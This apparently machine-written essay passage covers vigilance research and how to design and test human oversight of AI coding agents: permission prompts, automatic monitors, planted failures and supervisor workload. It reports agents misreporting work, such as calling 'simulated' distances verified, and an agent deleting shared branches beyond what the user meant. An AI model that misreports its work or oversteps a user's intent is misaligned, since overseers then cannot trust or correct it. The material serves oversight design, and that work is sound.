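In Becker's fourth experiment, 81 students searched for Ts and Os, and only some received feedback on planted targets. Planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.7% to 74.4% across both groups, and feedback did not reliably change the gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common.

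The group with feedback did find more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%. Becker and colleagues count this as a benefit of feedback, but the averages include a block in which neither group received any, and the advantage was not reliably larger in the block with feedback. The students in the feedback group may have been better searchers to begin with.

The case for telling people about planted failures they miss is stronger. Without feedback, students missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target that nobody notices cannot make targets seem more common. This feedback also avoids the problem with constant feedback, because it draws attention to failures without ever confirming that a normal item was normal.

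Depletion and underload theorists can agree that planting failures should raise detection, since the benefit comes from making failures less rare. They should disagree about how much detection declines over a watch. If planted failures replace normal items, the supervisor makes as many judgements as before, so depletion theorists should expect detection to start higher but fall just as steeply. Underload theorists should expect a smaller fall, because the supervisor now has something to find.

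Becker and colleagues compared whole blocks, so their results cannot show which of these predictions is right. They also describe work by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the job more engaging. The screeners' reports fit the underload account, but the higher detection fits either, so planted failures are worth trying whichever account is right.

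### When supervisors learn to spot the fakes

A supervisor who can tell which failures are planted can score well without getting better at finding real ones. Airport screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some fictional threats were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When 51 screeners then rated 600 images from one airport, they judged 34% unrealistic because the threat was oddly placed or aligned, or the scenario was implausible.

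That figure may be too high for ordinary work. The raters knew that every image contained a fictional threat, and they had just spent an hour learning about typical flaws. When asked only whether the threat looked artificial, they said yes for just 14%. The airport's screeners detected 88% of fictional threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues still think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. Comparisons between screeners are more trustworthy, since those who did better on fictional threats also did better on a certification test.

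Most of the unrealistic images had an identifiable cause. Screeners objected to 65% of images in which the software placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but to only 8% of those in which it placed one inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often but still using trays sometimes, because screeners might otherwise learn that trays are safe. Similarly, in any supervisory job, supervisors will eventually notice if planted failures never appear at night or in one particular system.

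### When real failures look different

Practicing on realistic copies of known failures may not prepare supervisors for an unfamiliar one. In Becker's second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was of one kind, detection of that kind improved most and detection of the other did not improve at all. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students and found that they looked first at objects resembling the more frequently planted target. The planted targets had taught them where to look, which helps only if the next real failure resembles those planted.

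Seeing one target often may help people find a wider range of rare targets outside the laboratory, where categories have real-world meaning. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which frequent sightings of one tool helped people find a different, rare tool. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

This limitation could be serious for AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that limited human oversight may prevent harm in the average case but miss rare failures, particularly when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. As with cues, designers can plant only failures they have foreseen. Planting many kinds helps, but each kind then appears less often. If 1% of events are planted failures spread evenly over 50 kinds, each kind appears once in 5,000 events, which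 is almost as rare as a real failure.

It makes sense to plant failures that share a broad feature, such as an action outside the system's assigned task, and to vary everything else. The designer should also keep some kinds of failure out of training and use them only for testing. If supervisors catch the familiar kinds and miss the unfamiliar ones, they have learned the programme's examples rather than the shared feature.

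### When every alarm might be a test

If one event in 100 is a planted failure and one in 10,000 is a real failure, about 99 of every 100 failures the supervisor meets are planted. A supervisor who assumes the next failure is a test will nearly always be right. They may report it without hurrying, or wait to see whether a message appears.

Threat image projection limits this problem by revealing that a threat is fake only after the screener has responded, so a screener who wants a good score has to treat every threat as real until then. A few seconds' hesitation matters little while a bag sits on a belt, but a car at 60 mph travels about 27 metres every second. Where time matters, the designer should score how quickly supervisors respond as well as whether they do.

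Revealing the fake straight away also means that supervisors press the button many times a month but almost never practise what comes next, such as isolating the bag or taking over a system that has gone wrong. Occasional full exercises that reveal the fake only after the supervisor has dealt with the failure would give them practice at these later steps.

Such exercises need care in a live system, because an artificial hazard that makes a driver brake hard could cause a real collision, and a planted fault could hide a real one that occurs at the same time. It is safest to plant the failure in the display or record the supervisor reads, and to use software that intercepts the supervisor's response before it reaches the real system and removes the fake immediately if a real failure occurs.

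## Designing human oversight of AI agents

People who oversee AI agents may do any of three jobs. They may watch an agent as it works and stop it if it goes wrong. They may approve its steps, in which case the agent shows a proposed action and waits for an answer before going further. Or they may review the finished work, such as a new piece of code, before anyone uses it. Companies describe all three as having a human in the loop, but the jobs make different demands on attention.

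| | Watching live | Approving steps | Reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | High: every action of every agent | Dozens or hundreds of requests a day | Low: a few large items an hour |
| Who sets the pace | The agent | The supervisor, although the agent stands idle until they answer | The supervisor |
| What to remember | The goal, the plan and what the agent has done so far | What the user asked for, and earlier steps that explain the request | The requirements, which can be kept in view |
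| Silent failures | Common: harmful actions look like the rest | Partly silent: a prompt appears, but harmless actions produce the same prompt | Very common: obvious failures have usually come to light already |
| Resemblance to a laboratory watch | Close | Partial | Weak |

Watching an agent live is similar enough to a laboratory vigilance task for both accounts to apply. The agent keeps going whether or not anyone is looking, and nearly everything it does is harmless. A supervisor watching many agents may be overloaded, while one watching a single slow agent may have almost nothing to do.

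When supervisors approve an agent's steps, a request doesn't disappear if they look away, so the job is closer to screening bags than to watching for a brief signal. But supervisors give the same answer nearly every time, and mindlessness theorists expect this repetition to make their responses automatic.

Reviewers can take as long as they like over an item that remains available. They may tire over an afternoon, but a moment's inattention does less harm because they can reread the line. The rarity of targets should still affect their response criterion.

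One advantage of live watching over review is the chance to stop an error before the agent builds on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. An error typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and roughly another two-thirds of the run passed before it showed in the result. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the end, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

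No people took part in those runs, so the runs don't show how many of the errors a live supervisor would have caught. Evidence that is obvious to someone tracing a known failure may be easy to miss as it scrolls past.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

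An acceptance rate can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who rejects every dangerous request, plus 2.9% of the harmless ones because they would prefer a different command, accepts 97% of requests. So does a supervisor who accepts every dangerous request and rejects 3% of the harmless ones at random.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about them, though people may also reject a plan over a matter of taste, since it gives them more to disagree with. Approving a plan also doesn't replace checking what the agent then does. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

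Acceptance rates also leave out the permission requests that people have turned off. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Many people who start by approving steps therefore end up watching the agent live instead, and some may not watch at all.

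Planting a failure measures attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

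This drop looks like a vigilance decrement, and either account could explain it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been rushing. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands at each stage, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognizing danger or just more willing to approve commands.

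For a designer, the detection rate at the start of a session matters more than how far it later drops. Even early in a session, testers let through five in six dangerous commands. If breaks had kept everyone at that early level, detection would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

The testers may have been unusually careless, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose and nobody had told them that the study was about dangerous commands. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its automatic check. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions by agents that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic warned that the check might be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

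### Defects in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how people review an agent's finished work. Each of 36 participants did six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

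Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they resolved 51% in the second round. They were usually confident even when they missed a defect. Of the 43 misses with a valid confidence rating, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the balance was not zero.

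In 23 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants ran only general checks. In 40, they tested something related to the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were resolved in other ways.

Depletion and underload explain little about why reviewers miss silent defects. A reviewer who never thinks of testing a refund will miss a defect in refunds, no matter how rested or interested they are. Skill probably matters more. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

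Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Extra time may help people find defects, but people who find one also need time to fix it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants resolved 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) in the task directly after a visible failure, but only 9% (1 of 11) when a correct task came in between. They suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time.

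The result is fragile, partly because the 11 cases came from only six people. Detection was about 40% overall, whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. If the effect of a visible failure simply wore off, detection should have returned to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps the correct task restored people's trust in the agent and made them less careful, but with so few people the low figure could also be largely due to chance.

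Each task in the experiment took only minutes, so it does not test a long watch. The agent's code was also faulty in four of the six tasks, and one participant became suspicious enough after the first round to look for traps. An engineer whose agent is right 99 times in 100 has much less reason to be suspicious, and research on rare targets suggests they would find a smaller share of defects. On the other hand, some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and people may check more carefully when their own company will run the code.

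### Sorting the proposed remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires, and they list remedies drawn from earlier research. Some reduce the supervisor's load, and others add engagement. Their position paper doesn't test the remedies on people overseeing agents.

| Remedy | Main effect | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Batching: the agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together | Less load | The agent may build on an error before anyone looks |
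| Limited permissions: the agent acts freely within set bounds and asks before crossing them | Less load | The supervisor has long quiet spells and little practice |
| Automatic checks | Less load | The supervisor may stop looking for anything the checks seem to cover |
| Breaks and shifts | Less load | Knowledge is lost at each handover |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | More engagement | Every decision takes longer |
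| Reasoning prompts, such as asking what evidence would change the supervisor's mind | More engagement | People may learn a stock answer |
| Regular practice without AI | More engagement, and it maintains skill | It takes time away from oversight |

The two kinds of remedy conflict most clearly over small requests. A supervisor with 60 requests an hour has one minute for each, so recording a view first could double the work. With four batches an hour, two extra minutes on each would take only eight minutes of the hour. Designers therefore have to reduce the load before supervisors will have time for most of the engaging remedies.

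Theorists would also disagree about the quiet spells that result from limiting an agent's permissions. Depletion theorists would count them as rest, while underload theorists would see them as time when the supervisor's attention can drift.

Automatic checks can make human reviewers' job easier or harder, depending on which items they pass on to them. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its check flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of real actions that overstepped. If it did equally well on 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, it would flag about 480, of which 83, or roughly one in six, would be dangerous. The unflagged actions would include the other 17 dangerous ones, or about one in 5,900.

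A supervisor who reviews the flagged actions has a short list on which dangerous actions are common. By the formula for the best response criterion, someone with a d′ of 3 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch 84% of the dangerous actions on that list, but only 8% of those that were not flagged. People should therefore spend most of their time on flagged actions but, as with cues, still inspect some of the others. Anthropic's system instead returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer route, and calls on a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

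Automatic review of finished code still leaves many bugs for people to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

### Friction that makes people think

Deliberate friction makes a decision take more time or effort so that people think about it. Permission prompts are one example, but approving them can become a habit, and clicking a second confirmation button probably would too.

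Dissanayake's results also suggest that activity is a poor sign of whether someone is thinking. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A tool that required constant input could interrupt reviewers' reading and reasoning.

Friction is more useful when it requires the supervisor to supply information that only they have. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automatic check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A prompt that asks which branches to delete gets the user's intent from the user, who knows it better than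 the check does, and it can't be answered with a reflexive yes.

Such questions take time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note early evidence that people dislike tools designed to reduce overreliance. Designers should probably save these questions for irreversible actions. If they appear on every file edit, people will try to turn them off.

### Thirty thousand agents

Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Giving each decision ten seconds of human attention would have taken about 17,000 people working full time.

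Automatic monitors screened every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, another system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automatic review, and about 50 a week reached people. A small team can read 50 records carefully, but it sees only what the monitors select, and the published figures don't include the number of harmful actions the monitors let through.

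### Four engineers and forty agents

A billion decisions a month from 30,000 agents is about 45 an hour per agent. Suppose four engineers supervise 40 coding agents that work at this rate. Together the agents make 30 decisions a minute, the same rate at which Greenlee's busier drivers had to judge cars. If each decision took six seconds to inspect, one person would need three minutes to inspect every minute of work. The engineers cannot watch everything live, so they have to leave live checks to automatic monitors and concentrate on requests and finished work.

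Suppose each agent asks for permission six times an hour and finishes a piece of work every two hours. The team then receives 240 requests and 20 finished pieces an hour. Answering a request carefully takes one minute, and reviewing a finished piece carefully takes 11 minutes, about as long as Dissanayake's participants spent when they resolved a silent defect. The team therefore needs 460 minutes every hour. If each engineer can give 45 minutes, the team has only 180, enough for 39% of the work.

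The engineers would probably not cut time equally from requests and reviews. An unanswered request leaves an agent idle, so they would answer requests first. If they hurry and spend 15 seconds on each request, requests take 60 minutes, which leaves 120 minutes for the 20 reviews, or six minutes each. Dissanayake's participants spent about that long when they missed the defect.

Depletion and mindlessness theorists could both support, as a first step, letting agents read and edit files inside their own projects, where any change can be undone, and having them ask only before actions that are irreversible or reach outside the project. If this cut requests from 240 an hour to 24, it would save effort and remove most of the repetitive approvals. The two theories imply different uses for the time saved.

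**Under the depletion account**, each engineer reviews for 40 minutes an hour and rests away from the screen for 20 while finished work waits in a queue. Automatic tests run before anyone opens the code. Each piece arrives with its requirements and a list of what the tests covered, so the engineer has less to remember.

In the design based on the underload account, each engineer reviews for 45 minutes an hour and writes code without AI for the other 15. Before opening a finished piece of work, they note how they would have approached it and which cases might break it. This step adds two minutes to each review.

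**Under both theories**, each engineer reviews for 40 minutes, rests for ten minutes, and codes without AI for ten minutes. Engineers keep using the tests and the lists, but they record their own view first only for the third of the work that could do the most harm.

| | Original job | Depletion design | Underload design | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 240 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
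| Minutes per finished piece | 11 | 11 | 13 | 11 or 13 |
| Minutes needed per hour | 460 | 244 | 284 | 257 |
| Minutes available per hour | 180 | 160 | 180 | 160 |
| Share the team can review carefully | 39% | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Agents it could supervise in full | 15 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing routine requests, but none of the designs lets four engineers review everything from 40 agents. The team has to run fewer agents, hire more engineers or leave some work unreviewed. If it leaves some unreviewed, it should still review all the work that could do the most harm and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, it won't learn how often the supposedly safe work is wrong.

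Engineers can also miss defects in the work they review. If they resolved 51% of the silent defects in that work, as Dissanayake's participants did in their second round, the combined design would resolve about 32% of all silent defects. The underload design covers slightly less work than the depletion design, so it resolves more defects only if its extra activities raise the share resolved in reviewed work from 51% to more than about 53%. That seems possible, since many of Dissanayake's participants never tested anything related to the requirements, and writing down what might break could prompt engineers to do so.

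The remaining 24 requests an hour could still make reviews worse by interrupting them, as other duties interrupted the pilots' callouts. The team can have one engineer answer all the requests while the other three review undisturbed. That engineer receives a request every two and a half minutes on average and has to stay ready between them, so this job is the most like a laboratory vigilance task. It should have the shortest turns, and anything the engineer does between requests should be easy to drop. The team loses some review time this way, because a careful review takes too long to fit between requests.

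## Testing whether supervisors catch failures

The team has to test its own post to find out whether the four engineers would catch more defects with more rest or with more varied work. A good test measures how many failures supervisors catch and, if they catch fewer as a watch goes on, gives some clue to the cause.

### Setting up the test

1. Decide beforehand what counts as a detection, including which action the supervisor must take and how soon. For someone overseeing an AI agent, it might mean stopping the agent before a harmful command takes effect. Spotting the command afterwards would then be a miss. Supervisors' confidence is no substitute, because Dissanayake's code reviewers were usually confident even about tasks in which they had missed a defect.

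2. Take the planted failures from incident records, in roughly the proportions in which they happen, and add some kinds the post has never seen. Include some that are glaring and some that are barely visible.

3. For each failure, record the time on watch and the load, as in a trial of watch lengths, and also who was on watch. Choose the times at random so that nobody can predict them.

4. Plant some near misses too, meaning harmless events that resemble failures, such as an agent deleting a file that the user told it to delete. Otherwise supervisors may raise too few false alarms to be worth counting.

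### When a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity

The detection rate in each period of the watch shows whether it declines and by how much, but not why. The false alarm rate should distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion, but Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that it can't if supervisors raise almost no false alarms from the start.

Suppose a supervisor's sensitivity stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 0.72 to 1.16. Detection falls from 90% to 80%. The underlying false-alarm rate falls from 0.33% to 0.08%, but with only 200 normal items in each period, the supervisor could easily raise no false alarms in either. A rate of exactly zero makes d′ infinite, so analysts often substitute half a false alarm, which puts F at 0.25% both times. The estimates are then

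early d′ = 1.28 + 2.81 = 4.09

late d′ = 0.84 + 2.81 = 3.65.

The supervisor seems to have lost 0.44 of sensitivity but has really lost none.

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many published losses of sensitivity might be illusions of this kind. They included 50 near misses in their animal-word task so that it would produce enough false alarms to test this.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that a lack of false alarms also distorts estimates of the criterion, so it is no reason to distrust only the sensitivity figures. The example supports this, since the estimated criterion rises by 0.22, half the real increase. They also objected that near misses create a third kind of item, so people need one criterion to separate ordinary words from animals and another to separate other animals from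 four-legged ones. The usual formulas assume a single criterion.

Another of their objections is weaker. They argued that the many ordinary words would have depleted the resources people needed to tell targets from near misses. If so, people should have become worse at telling them apart, but by Thomson's measure they did not.

Fraulini and colleagues also doubted Thomson's results, which came from a 12-minute online task that people could do anywhere. The same five researchers later gave the task to 130 people in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that they replicated Thomson's results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures, so the online setting probably doesn't explain those results. Both sides accept that the criterion may become stricter during a watch, but they disagree about whether sensitivity also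 falls.

### Varying how obvious the failures are

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point to the more basic problem that hits and false alarms provide only two numbers, while at least four things can change during a watch. Sensitivity and the criterion can change, people may lapse more often, and during a lapse they may become less likely to guess that a failure is present.

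Researchers can separate these four by varying how obvious the signals are and plotting the share that people report at each level. The result is usually an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Guessing raises the bottom of the curve, and lapses lower the top because someone who has stopped paying attention will miss even an obvious failure.

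*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task and attributed the decline to the criterion and lapses.

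In the largest new experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity. They had 356 people watch pairs of small marks amid moving visual noise, at 40 pairs a minute, and report when the marks were unusually far apart. Participants' criterion became stricter and their lapses increased, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a poorly specified model.

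They regard these results as a challenge to the depletion account. The results do undermine its usual form, in which depletion reduces sensitivity, but depletion might also cause lapses. A loss of sensitivity would not have proved depletion either, because resource-control theory also predicts one, as Gyles and colleagues note.

Gyles and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the work of supervisors who read figures. People saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged which of two sources they came from. Between the first four minutes and the last four, people lapsed more often but also estimated the average reading more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, so detection changed little. Lapses can therefore increase even when the detection rate is steady.

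Few workplaces could plant enough failures to draw a whole curve, but a designer can plant some obvious ones that anyone paying attention would catch. If supervisors miss more of these obvious failures late in the watch than early on, lapses have probably increased. If they miss more of the doubtful failures but not the obvious ones, and also report fewer near misses, they have probably become more cautious about reporting.

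### Asking supervisors about the work

A high score on a workload questionnaire doesn't show whether a supervisor has too much work or too little, because people can find monotonous work demanding. Grier's inspectors rated their workload near the top of the scale even though almost nothing happened. According to Fraulini and colleagues, who defend the depletion account, Smit and colleagues argued that the demand comes from the monotony itself. High ratings are therefore consistent with either account.

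Stress questionnaires are somewhat more informative, because a drop in engagement without distress suggests underload. A common one measures engagement by asking about energy, motivation and concentration. But people usually fill it in only before and after a watch, so it can't show whether engagement fell before detection got worse or afterwards, when supervisors noticed they were doing badly.

Thought probes interrupt people during the task to ask what they were just thinking about. According to Guidetti and colleagues, unrelated thoughts should become rarer over time if vigilance declines because mental resources run out, and more common if it declines because the task fails to hold attention.

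In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students press a key for every digit except 3, and asked them about mind wandering 15 times in about ten minutes. Mind wandering became more common during the task. The students' accuracy fell by about 7%, and it tended to fall more in those whose mind wandering increased more (a correlation of −0.48).

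This counts against the simplest depletion theory, but growing exhaustion could cause both changes. The rise was also small, from 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale where 1 meant completely on task and 5 completely off it. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* reports that minds usually wander more in easier tasks, but researchers have also found the opposite, so a high rate of mind-wandering doesn't prove that the job is too easy.

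Probes can also change the watch they are meant to measure. Schwartzman's students averaged 7.4 seconds per probe, or nearly two minutes in total. Underload theorists would expect these interruptions to reduce the decline in vigilance. A designer who uses probes should limit them to a few watches and use the same number of probes with each version of the job.

### Eye and brain measures

An eye tracker can separate failures the supervisor never looked at from those they looked at but did not report. Only the first kind would need a display that draws the eye to the right place. But eye movements can't show why someone stopped looking. Gartenberg's participants looked at fewer of the letters as the watch went on, and the cause could be tiredness or boredom.

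Brain recordings are just as ambiguous. In many studies, alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, grow stronger as a task goes on. Hemmerich and colleagues report three interpretations of this increase: the brain is processing less information, the person is working harder to stay vigilant, or the person's mind is wandering.

In their cueing experiment, Kamzanova and colleagues compared several brain measures, including the task load index, which relates slower waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back. They expected the index to rise as resources ran low and to be higher in students without cues, who had the harder job. Instead, it fell over time and was higher in students with cues. They suggest that the index may measure something different in a vigilance task than in the complex tasks where others had tested it. If so, a designer can't use it to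 judge whether a new post is overloaded.

Depletion theorists also point out that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch. Fraulini and colleagues cite evidence that it slows more when the task loads memory, as one would expect if mental fuel were limited. But blood flow might also slow because people are trying less hard.

### How many failures the test needs

If supervisors catch all 59 of 59 independent planted failures, the designer can be 95% confident that they detect at least 95% of such failures. If the true detection rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Showing a higher detection rate with the same confidence requires many more planted failures.

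| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A miss doesn't prove that detection is below the standard. Supervisors who catch 98% of failures on average would miss at least one of 59 about 70% of the time.

Finding a decline takes more failures. If detection is p₁ early in the watch and p₂ late, and p̄ is their average, the number needed in each period is

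n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The required n is 199 for a fall from 90% to 80%, and nearly 700 for a fall from 90% to 85%.

These figures assume that results are independent, but they aren't when the same few people each face many failures. Suppose four in five supervisors catch every failure and the fifth catches 60%, so that average detection is 92%. The chance of no misses would be under 1% if 59 supervisors faced one failure each, but 51% if three supervisors faced about 20 each, because about half of all groups of three would include no weak supervisor.

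Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. In this example ρ is about 0.35, so the 59 failures provide only about as much information as eight independent ones.

Comparing early and late detection in the same people removes lasting differences in skill, but people also decline at different rates. In Schwartzman and colleagues' study, some people's response times became erratic faster than others'. Ten people who each faced 20 failures in each period would supply about the 199 needed. But if people's true declines averaged ten percentage points with a standard deviation of ten, the designer would need about 20 people. With fewer than ten people, even unlimited failures would not give an 80% chance of finding the decline.

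### A trial for one post

The most direct way to tell the theories apart at a particular post is to change the job and see whether the decline in vigilance changes. Suppose 12 supervisors each inspect 20 items a minute for 40 minutes. A two-by-two trial would have them work at that rate and at a slower one, such as ten items a minute, each with and without an added activity, such as a short spoken question every five minutes.

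Each supervisor should work under all four conditions in random order, with the same breaks and feedback throughout. Planted failures should make up the same share of items in every condition, say 2%. Planting the same number at both loads would make failures a larger share of items at the lighter load, which could make supervisors more willing to report them. Some failures should occur during the questions, so that the trial also measures any distraction they cause.

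The main result is the fall in detection from the first ten minutes to the last ten. The designer needs about 196 failures in each period under each condition, or about 1,570 in all, to have an 80% chance of finding that one change alters this fall by ten points. A watch with normal load has four failures in each period and a lighter one has two, so the trial needs 294 watches. That is about 25 per supervisor, or five weeks at one watch per working day. The trial would take longer if supervisors differed greatly from one another in how they responded to the changes.

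The invented results below show what would favour each account. Each number is the fall in detection, in percentage points.

| What the result would favour | Normal load, no activity | Normal load, activity | Lighter load, no activity | Lighter load, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Underload | 10 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Both: the activity overloads busy supervisors but helps idle ones | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
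| Both, or mindlessness alone | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the results favour depletion, the designer should lighten the load and leave out the activity. If they favour underload, the designer should keep the normal load and add the activity. In the third row, the designer should add the activity only with the lighter load. A trial of this size can detect such a reversal only if the activity's effect differs greatly between the two loads, as it does here, by 20 points. The trial would have to be four times as long to detect a ten-point difference reliably.

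The last row is harder to interpret. A lighter load and added activity might each remove a separate cause of the decline, but mindlessness theorists could also explain both benefits, because people are less likely to form a routine when work is less repetitive and more varied. The designer can adopt both changes without deciding which explanation is right.

The trial may also find no clear difference. Before it starts, the designer should decide on the smallest improvement that would justify a change, perhaps five points. Afterwards, they should calculate a 95% confidence interval for each change's effect, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval runs from a three-point improvement to a three-point worsening, the change is not justified. If it runs from a 14-point improvement to a six-point worsening, the trial was too small, and the designer should extend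 it or combine it with trials at posts that do the same work.

Until then, the designer should shorten watches if handovers allow and make failures easier to see, since both accounts support those changes. It makes sense to use whichever of the four conditions had the best detection in its worst ten minutes, or the cheapest if they are close. If detection was poor from the first minute and never fell, the designer should first check whether supervisors can recognize the failures at all, because neither load nor boredom over time is the main problem.

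## Deciding how far to rely on a human in the loop

A trial like the one just described takes at least five weeks, and employers may put a person in the loop without running one. A sceptic could object that these employers have no grounds for relying on that person. The two main accounts of vigilance often recommend opposite designs, so the sceptic could conclude that nobody knows how to keep a supervisor alert and that a human in the loop offers no real protection.

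This objection conflates three uncertainties: whether detection declines during a watch, why it declines, and how much it declines in a given job. Theorists mainly dispute the second, but a safeguard's value depends on how many failures people catch. A supervisor who catches 95% of failures at the start of a watch and 93% at the end is a good safeguard, whatever explains the two-point drop. Anthropic's testers, who let through most dangerous commands even early in a session, would have been a poor safeguard even if their detection had never declined. Similarly, doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it did so.

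So the objection applies when the two accounts conflict and nobody has measured detection in the job, as when a designer halves the event rate. It doesn't apply if the designer has measured detection and found it high enough, or if both accounts favour the design, such as a display that makes failures easier to see.

The dispute still matters somewhat after supervisors' performance has been measured, because the job may change. Suppose supervisors catch 85% of failures, and then a better version of the automation halves the number of events they have to inspect. The two accounts generally predict opposite effects on the decline in vigilance, and designers can't tell from the old 85% figure which is right. They need to know the cause mainly to predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested, so the dispute matters most in jobs that change faster than anyone can test them.

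### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. In Hancock's view, observers adapt sensibly to poor conditions imposed on them by others. He would describe the classic curve as growing "invigilance" rather than shrinking capacity. He holds display designers responsible for improving matters and thinks well-designed work should spare people from enforced monitoring altogether.

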